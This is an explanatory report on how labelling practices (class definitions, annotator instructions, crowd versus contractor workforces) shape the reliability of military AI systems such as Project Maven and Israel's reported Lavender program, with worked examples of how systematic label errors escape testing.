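# How Annotation Workforce Practices Shape the Reliability of Military AI Systems

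## What labelled data does in a military AI system

Armed forces use AI systems to find vehicles in drone video, search satellite images, transcribe intercepted speech and summarise documents. Developers build many of these systems by supervised learning. People called annotators attach the right answer, known as a label or annotation, to each of a large number of examples, and a computer then adjusts a model until its output matches the labels. Label quality matters because the labels define the task. If annotators mark farm pickups as military vehicles, a model trained successfully on those labels will report such pickups as military vehicles.

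The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to automate some of the work of watching drone video. Much of it now belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and intelligence from satellite and aerial images. In August 2024, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced plans to spend more than $700 million on labelling, which he called "the essence of ML [machine learning] for computer vision" (Defense One, *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort*).

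### How a detector learns from labels

A detector is a model that finds objects in an image and names the class of each. To build one that finds vehicles in drone video, a team picks thousands of frames (still images) from past flights. On each frame, an annotator draws a rectangle around every vehicle and chooses its class from a fixed class list, here car, truck and bus. The computer stores each rectangle as a class name and four numbers (two for the position of a corner, then the width and the height).

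The detector itself is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. For each frame it produces boxes of its own, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Early in training these are nearly useless. A program compares them with the annotator's boxes and works out the loss, a number that rises with every disagreement: a vehicle without a box, a box over bare ground, a box in slightly the wrong place, a truck under the name of a bus. The program then nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss and moves on to the next frames, many thousands of times over. In symbols, training looks for weights $w$ that make

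$$L(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where $x_i$ is one of the $N$ frames, $f_w(x_i)$ is the detector's output for it, $y_i$ is the annotator's label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. The formula has a place for the label and none for the vehicle. Where the two differ, training pulls the detector toward the label.

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned edges, textures and shapes from a large stock of ordinary photographs, so it has less to learn from the military labels. But the trucks in those photographs are mostly seen from the roadside, so the new labels must still supply the distinctions that an intelligence analyst cares about.

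Training a detector takes many labelled images. People had to label more than 150,000 images individually for Maven's first training sets, Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 2017, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. Allen explains that so many are needed because altitude, image resolution, viewing angle and the density of objects change from one flight to the next. A detector trained only on trucks seen from high overhead in desert light may fail on trucks seen at a slant in a wet town. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Careful labelling does not fix this problem, because the missing scenes are not in the data being labelled.

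A detector with enough weights can nearly memorise its training frames, so its agreement with those labels is weak evidence of how it will perform on new frames. Developers therefore hold back a test set of labelled frames used only to score the model. Two video frames a second apart are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can still score well by memorising. Holding back whole flights avoids this.

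### Precision and recall

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box it reports counts as a hit. Under a common rule, a box is a hit if it has the same class name as the annotator's box and the area the two boxes share is at least half the total area they cover.

Say the test set holds 100 vehicles. The detector reports 90 boxes, and 72 of them are correct. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there and correctly named, which here is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector correctly reports, which here is 72 out of 100, or 72%. Eighteen of the boxes are wrong, and 28 vehicles have no correct box.

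Improving one of these figures usually worsens the other. If a developer lowers the confidence score at which the detector reports a box, it might report 150 boxes with 90 hits, raising recall to 90% but lowering precision to 60%. An analyst who looks at every alert anyway may prefer that setting, because a false alarm takes only a glance to dismiss, while a miss leaves a vehicle undetected. Someone who passes detections straight on to others probably would not. A single accuracy figure does not show how a system balances the two kinds of error. Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, put the accuracy of Maven's first detections at around 50 percent, but a reader cannot work out from that number alone how many vehicles went unseen.

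### Four ways to get a label wrong

An annotator who draws boxes around objects and names them can make four kinds of mistake, two of which are missing an object and marking one that isn't there. If the annotator misses a truck half hidden under trees and the detector finds it during training, the training program treats the correct box as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to suppress it. A mistaken box around a shed roof or a shadow trains the detector to report similar roofs and shadows as objects.

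A badly placed box can cut off a truck's cab or include a strip of road. Placement errors matter more for small objects, which are common in drone video. If an annotator draws a box of the right size for a truck 20 pixels long and 10 wide, but places it 7 pixels too far along the truck's length, its overlap ratio with the correct box is 130/270, or about 0.48. That is below the usual cut-off, so a perfectly placed detection counts as a miss. For a truck ten times as long and wide, the same 7-pixel error leaves a ratio of 0.93, well above the cut-off.

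The last kind of labelling error is a wrong class, such as a bus labelled as a truck. This error becomes more likely as the list of classes grows and the classes become more similar. Maven began with 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

How often annotators err is only half of what a developer needs to know. Imagine 1,000 trucks in the training frames, 100 of which carry the label "bus". In one version of the story the 100 are slips of the mouse, scattered over trucks of every sort. This is random label error. For any given type of truck the detector meets about nine correct labels for each wrong one, and "truck" remains the best answer. The arithmetic holds more generally. Suppose there are two classes, a fraction $e$ of labels flips at random, and an object of a certain appearance is a truck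 with probability $p$. Then the share of such objects with the label "truck" is

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e,$$

which stays above one half whenever $p$ does, so long as $e$ is below one half. The detector loses confidence, but with enough examples its choice does not change. (With few examples the slips cancel less well, and a large model may memorise some of them.)

In the other version, the 100 mislabelled trucks are all the ones with canvas covers, which the annotators took for buses. This is systematic label error. The overall error rate is still 10%, but a detector that fits its labels perfectly will classify every canvas-covered truck as a bus. More frames labelled by the same annotators will only reinforce the error.

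Testing may not reveal this error. Testers compute precision and recall against labels, and if the same annotators labelled the test set, canvas-covered trucks are labelled as buses there too. On a test set with the same mix of trucks, the detector could show 100% recall for trucks when its true recall is 90% overall and zero for trucks under canvas.

### What reliability means

A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a detector is reliable. Its precision and recall should hold steady in the conditions where units use it. The people who depend on it should know how often it errs, and on what. Testing should reveal its failures before they occur in the field. The detector in the canvas example might make the same mistake every day in every theatre, which would meet the first of these requirements but not the other two.

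Official statements describe reliability in similar but less specific terms. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) tied it to accurate and consistent outputs and a lower risk of catastrophic errors. NGA has also begun to accredit models. Whitworth (2024) announced the pilot scheme as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, including one used in its own part of Maven. A review of procedures can catch a careless split between training and test frames, but it will catch the problem with the canvas-covered trucks only if somebody rechecks the labels.

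### Project Maven in outline

By 2017 US drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. By Allen's account, a team of analysts working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of what a single drone's sensors produced. On 26 April of that year Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Project Maven's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work assigned the team to automate or assist the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, beginning with software to detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. The team's first listed task was to "organize a data-labeling effort", followed by developing or acquiring the algorithms.

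Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work, called preparing the data "inherently governmental". He said that analysts and engineers were cleaning the data and that a labelling company would provide services on unclassified and classified networks. The Intercept (2019) later reported, however, that crowd workers had unknowingly done some of the initial labelling. The first algorithms reached intelligence analysts in December 2017.

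The department deliberately started with drone video because it was forgiving of mistakes. Allen writes that experts had advised the department to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars fitted that description. The uses have since changed. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, that Cukor began work in 2018 with the software company Palantir and others on a platform to display video, other data and Maven's detections together. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 an Army corps began to test how the system could help with targeting, and Maven also began to train models on satellite photographs.

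The Pentagon started to divide Project Maven around 2022. NGA took over the geospatial part, the models that find objects in imagery and video, in January 2023, according to its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The same page attributes "millions of data labels" to NGA's Maven. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that NGA's Maven became a program of record, with a settled place in the defence budget, on 7 November 2023.

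The name Maven covers both a set of image models and a software platform, the Maven Smart System, and people often confuse them. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a memo of 9 March 2026 that moves the platform's administration from NGA to the Pentagon's central AI office. The article mentions no such move for NGA's image models. The central AI office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and in November its spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Smart System program, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) gives Pentagon figures showing that the platform grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September.

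Labels most directly affect the image models, but they also affect systems that use the models' detections. NGA feeds its detections into other platforms, and in the Smart System a user can turn a detection into an entry in a targeting workflow with a few clicks. If an annotator labelled canvas-covered trucks as buses, such a truck could enter that workflow as a bus years later. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether anything like this has happened. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Most measurements of label error come from civilian data, so applying them to Maven is an inference.

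### From a definition to the field

A label passes through many hands before it affects anything a soldier sees. The usual order of work is this:

1. Officials and developers settle the class list and write instructions for applying it.
2. Managers choose the annotators, who may be intelligence analysts, contractors with security clearances or crowd workers, and give them frames to label.
3. Where annotators disagree about the same object, a senior colleague decides, or the team keeps a record of the split.
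4. Reviewers check the work against labels that experts have settled with care. A model may also propose labels for people to accept or correct.
5. Developers train the detector.
6. Testers score it on the test set.
7. Units use it and report its mistakes, and the developers collect new data.

For a language model the order is much the same, except that annotators write or rate answers instead of drawing boxes.

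In Maven's early days, Shultz and Clarke write, data engineers bought large hard drives, mailed them to units in the field and asked for the richest data those units had. The drives then went to Special Operations Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida, where reviewers chose suitable data and labellers cleaned and catalogued it before it moved on to a laboratory. Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time. An arrangement like this shapes a detector before annotation begins, because annotators see only the terrain and vehicles in the data that the responding units considered rich enough to send.

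The work is also iterative. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that Maven's developers repeated their cycle of building, testing and fielding every six months, and that the team inspected the algorithms' performance each time. However, the team had not documented its metrics and procedures for monitoring the contractors, and the inspectors warned that lapses would become more likely as staff changed. The team supplied written procedures after the inspectors raised the issue in October 2021. Staff turnover is a risk for labels too. If each new version of a detector trains on the previous version's labels plus some new ones, a systematic error from the first year stays in the data until someone who knows what the annotators were told to do relabels it.

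## Label definitions and instructions

Before annotators can draw boxes around trucks, someone has to define what counts as a truck. These definitions go into a class list, with instructions for applying it. A bad definition causes systematic label errors, which careful annotators reproduce more consistently than careless ones.

### Writing the class list

Social scientists sorted texts into categories by hand long before machine learning needed training data, and annotation teams are still usually advised to follow their method. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. A team defines each label and adds examples, particularly of borderline cases. Annotators practise on a first batch and discuss their answers. If this reveals gaps in the definitions, the team rewrites them and treats the round as a pilot. The annotators then work separately,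 but some items are given to several of them so that the team can measure how often they agree.

A team labeling vehicles in drone video first has to list which objects count as vehicles. It must decide whether to include burnt-out wrecks, tractors and trucks carried on a transporter. Annotators don't draw boxes around objects that aren't on the list, so the detector learns to ignore them.

Label definitions also determine how narrow each class is. One reason to start with narrow classes is that a developer can later merge "fuel truck" and "cargo truck" into "truck" with a line of code, but to split "truck", annotators have to review the frames again. But each narrow class has fewer examples to learn from, and annotators asked whether a truck only 20 pixels long carries fuel will mostly guess.

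The instructions also have to cover hidden and blurred objects. Suppose the front half of a truck sticks out from under a tree. Some annotators will box the visible half, and others will box the whole truck, guessing at the hidden part. The first box covers half the area of the second, so their overlap ratio is 0.5, the usual cut-off for a hit. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but if the tree hid slightly more of the truck, a detector that had learned one convention would score a miss under the other.

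Finally, the team must decide whether an annotator may answer "unsure". Without that option people guess, often in favour of the most common class, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the real answers. If annotators can mark an area as unsure, developers can set the training program to ignore it, so that the detector is not penalised for anything it reports there. Annotators can overuse the option to skip hard cases, which are often the most useful for training the detector. Still, a similar option helped Geiger's team. Seven people labelled published research papers by answering up to fifteen questions about each, and for some questions "no information" was among the most common answers. A form without that option would have produced false findings where the papers gave no information.

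### What the image shows and what people infer

Anyone can check the label "truck" by looking at a clear image. Checking "military truck" also requires looking at paint, markings and nearby vehicles, and perhaps knowing who controls the road, because armies use civilian pickups and farmers buy surplus army trucks. "Combatant" is even harder to judge from an image. Under the legal test that the IDF, Israel's military, gave the Guardian newspaper, a person is a lawful target if he or she belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, but an annotator cannot see group membership in an image.

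Speech labels have the same divide. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reported that Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb. An internal Israeli audit found that a language system could not distinguish conversations about the fruit from conversations about explosives, according to two former senior military leaders cited in the NZ Herald's fuller version of the story. Bad labels are only one possible cause of this failure, but a transcriber who writes down "watermelon" correctly still needs to know who is speaking, and to whom, to label it "bomb."

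A label has construct validity if it captures the thing it names. Geiger and colleagues describe a US health-care model whose developers used the cost of each patient's care as a label for how ill the patient was. Two clerks copying out that cost would agree perfectly. But African American patients had historically had different access to care, so cost was a poor measure of their illness, and the classifier was biased against them. Another team said it could distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. Critics argued that it had built a smile detector, because its pictures of criminals were prison mugshots and its pictures of other people were professional profile photos.

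Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 trucks, 100 of them military, and annotators are instructed to label every green truck as military. Eighty of the military trucks are green, and so are 90 of the 900 civilian ones. The annotators all follow the rule without error, so they agree on every truck, and the detector learns the rule perfectly. Its precision and recall are both 100% on a test set labelled under the same rule. But it reports 170 trucks as military when only 80 of them are, so its true precision is 47% and its true recall is 80%.

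In symbols, let $g(x)$ be the label that the instructions prescribe for truck $x$ and $t(x)$ the truth. Agreement between annotators shows only that they all answered $g(x)$. A detector that reproduces those answers exactly is still wrong with probability

$$P\big(g(x)\neq t(x)\big),$$

here 110 in 1,000, or 11%. To find the error, someone has to compare labels with evidence from outside the image, such as a report from the ground about whose trucks they were. A team can also keep the inference out of the class list. Annotators then record "truck, green, canvas cover", and an analyst who can see those grounds decides whether the truck is military.

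### An experiment on instructions

Even well-chosen classes need to be explained to annotators, and the best evidence on how to explain them comes from a study of surgical video. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline the instruments in frames from keyhole-surgery video. Of these, 156 worked for four professional labelling companies and 708 were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

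The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions. The first had 168 words and covered common cases. The second had 446 words and added counterexamples and unusual cases, such as text that obscures part of the picture. The third had 961 words and illustrated the rules with pictures. Each annotator saw only one version, and the researchers answered no questions about it. Each of 234 frames went to four annotators per version at each of the five providers, for a total of 14,040 annotated images.

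To score an outline, the researchers compared its area $A$ with the area $B$ of a carefully checked reference outline, using the Dice coefficient

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A score of 0 counted as a severe error, because the annotator had either missed the instrument or outlined something else.

The longer text alone made no measurable difference, but adding pictures to it cut severe errors at all five providers, by between 14% and 52%. Compared with the shortest version, the illustrated one multiplied the odds of a severe error by 0.37, which would reduce a 20% chance to roughly 8%. The pictures mainly helped annotators notice instruments, especially in difficult frames with poor light or crossing instruments. They did not significantly improve how well annotators outlined the instruments they found.

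The professionals did far better than the crowd. With the shortest instructions, the companies made a median of 307 severe errors and the crowd workers 549. The median Dice scores were 0.93 and 0.67. However, each professional labelled 72 images and each crowd worker only four, and the two groups used different software, so practice and tools may account for some of the gap. The study also didn't fully isolate the effect of the pictures, because the illustrated version had twice as many words as the long text and covered more rare cases. It used only one dataset. The company that supplied the annotations, understand.ai, paid for part of the study and had employed Rädsch.

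The result should carry over fairly well to visible objects in defence. Spotting a truck under trees is much like spotting a clamp in shadow, and missed objects are among the errors that most damage a detector. Military analysts who already know the vehicles might gain less than these annotators did. The most useful example pictures would show rare equipment through the actual sensor, but those may be classified. Annotators without clearances might then get only text, the kind of help that made no difference in the experiment. The study offers little guidance on inferred labels, since a picture of a combatant mostly shows what one combatant was wearing.

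### Annotators who do not know the purpose

Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what makes instructions poor. It draws on interviews with 20 specialists in automated driving at six companies and four research institutes in Europe, and sorts the problems they described into 18 types.

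Some instructions were too long, and one annotation expert argued that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand a client's guidelines. Others were incomplete. One interviewee recalled that at first nobody had explained what to do when visibility was poor. Another said that guidelines asked for "relevant" pedestrians without defining the term, and that annotators disagreed over whether someone on a scooter qualified. "Relevant" is an inferred label, even though it looks like a simple description, because it depends on what the car is about to do.

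Several interviewees said that annotators often did not know what their labels were for. A machine learning expert had heard annotators say they could do better "if we knew what this was supposed to train for". Another interviewee warned against drawing boxes too small, because a car that underestimates an obstacle's size may hit it. An annotator who knows that the labels are for collision avoidance can draw the larger box when an edge is unclear, even without a rule for it. Knowledge of the purpose also tends to get lost along the supply chain, where car makers' requirements pass through several suppliers and reach annotators incomplete or altered. Teams that label in-house may explain the rules in meetings and never write them down.

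These are the opinions of experienced people, and the interviews cannot show how many labels each problem spoiled or how it affected a model. The researchers also dropped any theme that came up three times or fewer, so a rare but serious problem could be missing from their list. The mechanism does carry over to defence. Military labelling also passes through contractors, and secrecy gives managers an extra reason to withhold the purpose. Some crowd workers labelled Maven's data without knowing it, and a worker in that position has no reason to look more closely at a flatbed with a covered load. Whether this made the first detectors less accurate is unknown.

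### Lavender and the label "operative"

The most serious public dispute over a military label concerns Lavender, an Israeli program for finding suspected militants in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army had used the program to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and had relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

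By their account, Lavender learns the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data. It then gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, and officers decide how high a rating makes someone a target. The label is "operative", and the known members are the training examples.

The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender' and 'The Gospel' AI Systems Reportedly Used in Gaza Targeting Operations* reproduces an article that cites a source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender. He says the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, along with employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He feared that Lavender would then pick out other civilians who communicated in similar ways.

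His reasoning fits what outsiders know of the method. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool trained by positive-unlabelled learning, which the organisation believes was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. In this method, developers supply a set of known positives and a large set of unlabelled people, and the program ranks the unlabelled people by how closely they resemble the known positives. The data include no confirmed civilians, so there are no negative examples to lower a mistaken score.

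A simplified formula shows what a loose definition does. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the "operatives" in the training data are civil defence workers. Let $f_M(x)$, $f_C(x)$ and $f(x)$ be the frequency of a pattern of behaviour $x$ among militants, civil defence workers and the whole population. A program that has learned its examples well gives a person with that pattern a score proportional to

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,f_M(x)+\alpha\,f_C(x)}{f(x)}.$$

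Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of militants, 1% of the population and 40% of civil defence workers call ambulance stations frequently. If the training examples of militants include no civil defence workers, frequent calls are as common in the examples as in the population and raise no suspicion. If civil defence workers make up a tenth of the examples, frequent calls are 4.9 times as common there as in the population. A nurse who calls the same stations then looks almost five times as suspicious as the average person. The source did not say how large the real share of civil defence workers was.

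According to Abraham's sources, the army checked Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases. The army then approved general use. A sample of that size gives a reasonably precise estimate; with 300 people, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. The check's weakness is that "affiliation" was loosely defined, and a checker who applied the same definition would count a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

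The 90% figure also applied only to the rating threshold in force at the time. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. B. added that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine began to mark civil defence personnel and police officers. The share of real militants among the people marked later could therefore have been well below 90%. Sources said the only human check before a strike on a suspected junior militant's house was whether the target was a man, which would not have caught this kind of error.

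The IDF rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. On its page about the tools, the IDF says reports that they select targets autonomously are "completely false". Its denial that it uses AI for such predictions is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer spoke of a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", although Human Rights Watch could not establish for certain that this tool was Lavender.

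Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the press and military accounts, offers a different reading, in which people first specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine then finds profiles that fit. The definition would then enter as a rule instead of through examples. Even with a plain database of "military operatives", somebody has to decide who belongs in it.

The claim about civil defence workers in the training data comes from one anonymous man. The sample check and its 90% result also rest on unnamed sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the military's systems.

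Abraham returned to the subject in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. One interviewee helped develop Lavender and admits he was "uncomfortable", according to The National (2026). He is also anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether he is a second witness or the same man. The IDF responded that nobody could verify who the film's witnesses were or whether they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF issued a longer rebuttal in October, again denying that it let AI select targets.

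### When definitions age

A definition that was right when written can become wrong later, and the remedy depends on what has changed. If an army repaints its trucks, the old labels are still correct, and the detector only needs new frames of the repainted trucks. If the enemy starts mounting rocket launchers on trucks and analysts want a separate class for them, every old "truck" box may now be wrong. A class list can also fail when it is used in a new place. One specialist whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed had used an American list on a project and found that it had no class for trams.

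Changing label definitions takes far more work when annotators haven't already marked the relevant objects. Suppose a dataset of 150,000 frames, the size of Maven's first training sets, contains 60,000 boxes labelled "truck". To split that class, annotators only need to look at those boxes again, which would take about 170 hours at ten seconds per box. But if the team wants to add trailers, which the old instructions told annotators to ignore, someone has to search every frame. At a minute per frame, this would take 2,500 hours, or 5,000 if two people check each one. These times are guesses, but searching every frame would still take much longer than rechecking the truck boxes.

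The test set also has to be relabelled to match the new list, or the detector's scores will drop when it follows that list. Scores from before and after the change are then no longer comparable, which makes it harder for a manager who has to show steady progress. A contractor with a weekly quota of labels also has little reason to suggest the change.

Recording the date of each frame and the version of the instructions used to label it makes updates easier, because a team can pick out the labels that a change affects. One of the car industry interviewees warned that without such records, older datasets become outdated or inconsistent. Rädsch and colleagues leave open the question of how instructions should keep up with changing data.

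Inferred labels can become wrong without any visible change. A school that soldiers turn into a barracks, or a barracks that becomes a school, may look the same from above. Someone has to find out from other intelligence when the building's use changed, and then correct only the labels on frames taken after that date.

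## Who does the labelling, and how much expertise matters

Armed forces can give labelling to crowd workers who pick up small paid tasks on an open website, to a contractor's staff, or to their own intelligence analysts. One project may use more than one of these groups. For example, both analysts and crowd workers worked on Maven's early data.

On a crowd platform, a customer posts a task and a price, and anyone who meets the entry conditions can take it. As Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) describe in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, customers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then approve or reject each piece of work. Rejected work goes unpaid and lowers the worker's approval rating, which serves as their reputation on the site. A labelling company employs its annotators, usually full time and in one office. They work in small teams under an experienced colleague who checks their work. Some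 American companies employ cleared workers, whose security clearance lets them handle classified data.

| | Crowd platform | Contractor's staff | Serving analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low price per task, plus the cost of finding and redoing bad work | Contract price; clearances and secure offices add to it | A salary, and the analysis left undone |
| Speed | Hundreds of workers within days | Slower to recruit, then full time | Depends on how many analysts a unit can spare |
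| Skill | Varies widely; the customer has to test for it | The company trains its staff | Know the equipment, but may be new to drawing boxes |
| Secrecy | Unclassified data only; the client is often anonymous | Cleared staff can see classified data | Can see classified data and know its use |
| Feedback | Approval or rejection, and little else | A team leader, and a contact person for the client | Can talk to the people who use the detector |

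The entries for analysts are inferred from their jobs, not measured. Analysts probably have the least time to spare for labelling. Maven exists because they could not keep up with drone video, so every hour they spend drawing boxes adds to the backlog that the detector is meant to reduce. Labelling Maven's first training images alone could have taken one analyst well over a working year. It makes more sense for analysts to write the class definitions and decide how to label the hard frames. Rädsch and colleagues similarly suggest that medical labelling often needs a doctor's knowledge only for the instructions, though they did not compare doctors with other annotators.

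### What the crowd really costs

Crowd work can be both less reliable and more expensive than hiring a labelling company. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared four labelling companies with Mechanical Turk workers on outlining instruments in the same frames of surgical video. About a fifth of the crowd's images were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted just to collect the money, while the companies produced none. Among the remaining images, the share without a severe error was more than twice as high at every company as on the crowd platform. The companies charged 24.5% to 81.5% of what the crowd cost.

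If an image costs $c$ and a share $q$ of the images have no severe error, each good image costs

$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

Even the most expensive company charged 81.5% of the crowd's price and had at least twice the crowd's share of good images, so each good image cost at most 41% as much as one from the crowd. Accounting for spam widens the gap further.

This comparison may not hold for cleared workers. In their earlier experiment on instructions, Rädsch and colleagues described the companies' annotators as working in "best-cost countries", whereas a firm with cleared staff in Virginia pays very different wages. The two papers are also not independent, because both use the same kind of surgical video, three sets of instructions of the same lengths, and 708 crowd workers, who were apparently the same people.

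In the earlier paper, with other factors held equal, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times a crowd worker's. If a crowd worker had a 50% chance of making such an error, a professional's chance would be about 8%. Years of experience cannot explain the difference, because the crowd workers had been labelling for longer than the professionals. The professionals labelled for more hours a week, relied on the work as their main income and had managers. Any of these could matter, as could the larger number of images each of them labelled in the experiment.

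### CrowdFlower and the first Maven images

In October 2017, while working on Maven, Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform later renamed Figure Eight. Emails obtained by The Intercept show that these were wide-area motion images, which cover a large area in repeated shots. Workers identified parts of each image to teach Google's software to distinguish buildings, trees and other objects. Results came quickly over the next month as engineers improved the guidelines. This account fits the experimental evidence on instructions, but The Intercept gives no error rates, and the workers may also have improved with practice.

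Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role. He said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers stay anonymous. A former worker on the platform said people usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines recognise a product, but were not told which company would receive the data.

Crowdsourcing sites like Figure Eight paid as little as $1 an hour, and Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. The low pay is a labour issue, and the users' locations are a security problem for a military customer, which must assume that an adversary can see any image it posts. The crowd can label only the least sensitive images as a result. If those images differ from the ones the detector processes in use, for instance because they come from an older sensor, there will be a distribution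 shift even if the crowd labels every image correctly.

Workers sometimes guess what their labels are for. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) describes labelling satellite and aerial images on Mechanical Turk for a customer called GeoHIVE. She had studied geology and enjoyed marking whales, tortoises and solar panels. Several years later, she came across a task that involved marking border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and tyre tracks as examples. A set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. She completed a few, suspected that the labels would help someone catch migrants, and stopped working for GeoHIVE.

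Kauffman later learned that GeoHIVE belonged to the satellite company Maxar, which had contracts with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. She does not know who used her labels, and nothing in her account suggests they were wrong. But the customer lost an annotator with some training in reading terrain.

### Appen and the Somali recordings

Crowd platforms can handle speech data well. Appen, an Australian company, recruits gig workers worldwide to record, transcribe and translate speech, and sells the resulting datasets. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found $17 million in contracts that US military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020.

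Two of the contracts mention Somali. In one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations, with transcriptions, for building speech recognition systems. The other was for an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation technologies". There was too little Somali data to train a model well. A former manager, whom the article calls Will, said his teams had to standardise spelling across dialects, and that the only dictionary they could find was Italian to Somali.

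Sanctions made it hard to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, called Ismail in the article, started working for Appen while living in the Kakuma refugee camp, and transcribed and translated at various times between 2015 and 2018. He remembers having to play sentences in muffled recordings three or four times. Inaccurate transcripts came back to him. He thought the pay was good, but he and his friends wondered what the recordings were for.

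For this work, knowing Somali matters more than having a security clearance, and an open platform can recruit speakers whom an army cannot easily hire. But Ismail's clips were short and unconnected, so he could not have supplied labels that depend on knowing the speaker, such as the meaning of the code word "watermelon".

The investigation leaves several links unproven. The reporters could not establish that Ismail's own projects were for the military. Another Appen contract, worth $145,000, mentions the Rivet Joint, an American spy plane that intercepts communications, but they found no evidence that either Somali contract was connected to it. They also do not know whether Appen's data helped to process intercepted speech, rather than to test new equipment or train the crew. One military unit responded to a freedom-of-information request with 720 fully redacted pages. Appen did not respond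 to the reporters' questions. The article shows that Appen did not tell its workers what their work was for, but it gives no figures for the accuracy of their transcripts.

### Enabled Intelligence and the Sequoia contract

For its largest labelling project, NGA chose a company that specialises in classified work. In September 2024 it invited bids for Sequoia, a contract worth up to $708 million for a single company to supply labels to Maven and other programmes (NGA, 2024). Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, won it in September 2025. The contract runs for three years with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*.

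Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* names BAE Systems, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal among Enabled Intelligence's partners. Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, owned GeoHIVE when Kauffman worked for it, but that does not mean crowd workers label Sequoia data.

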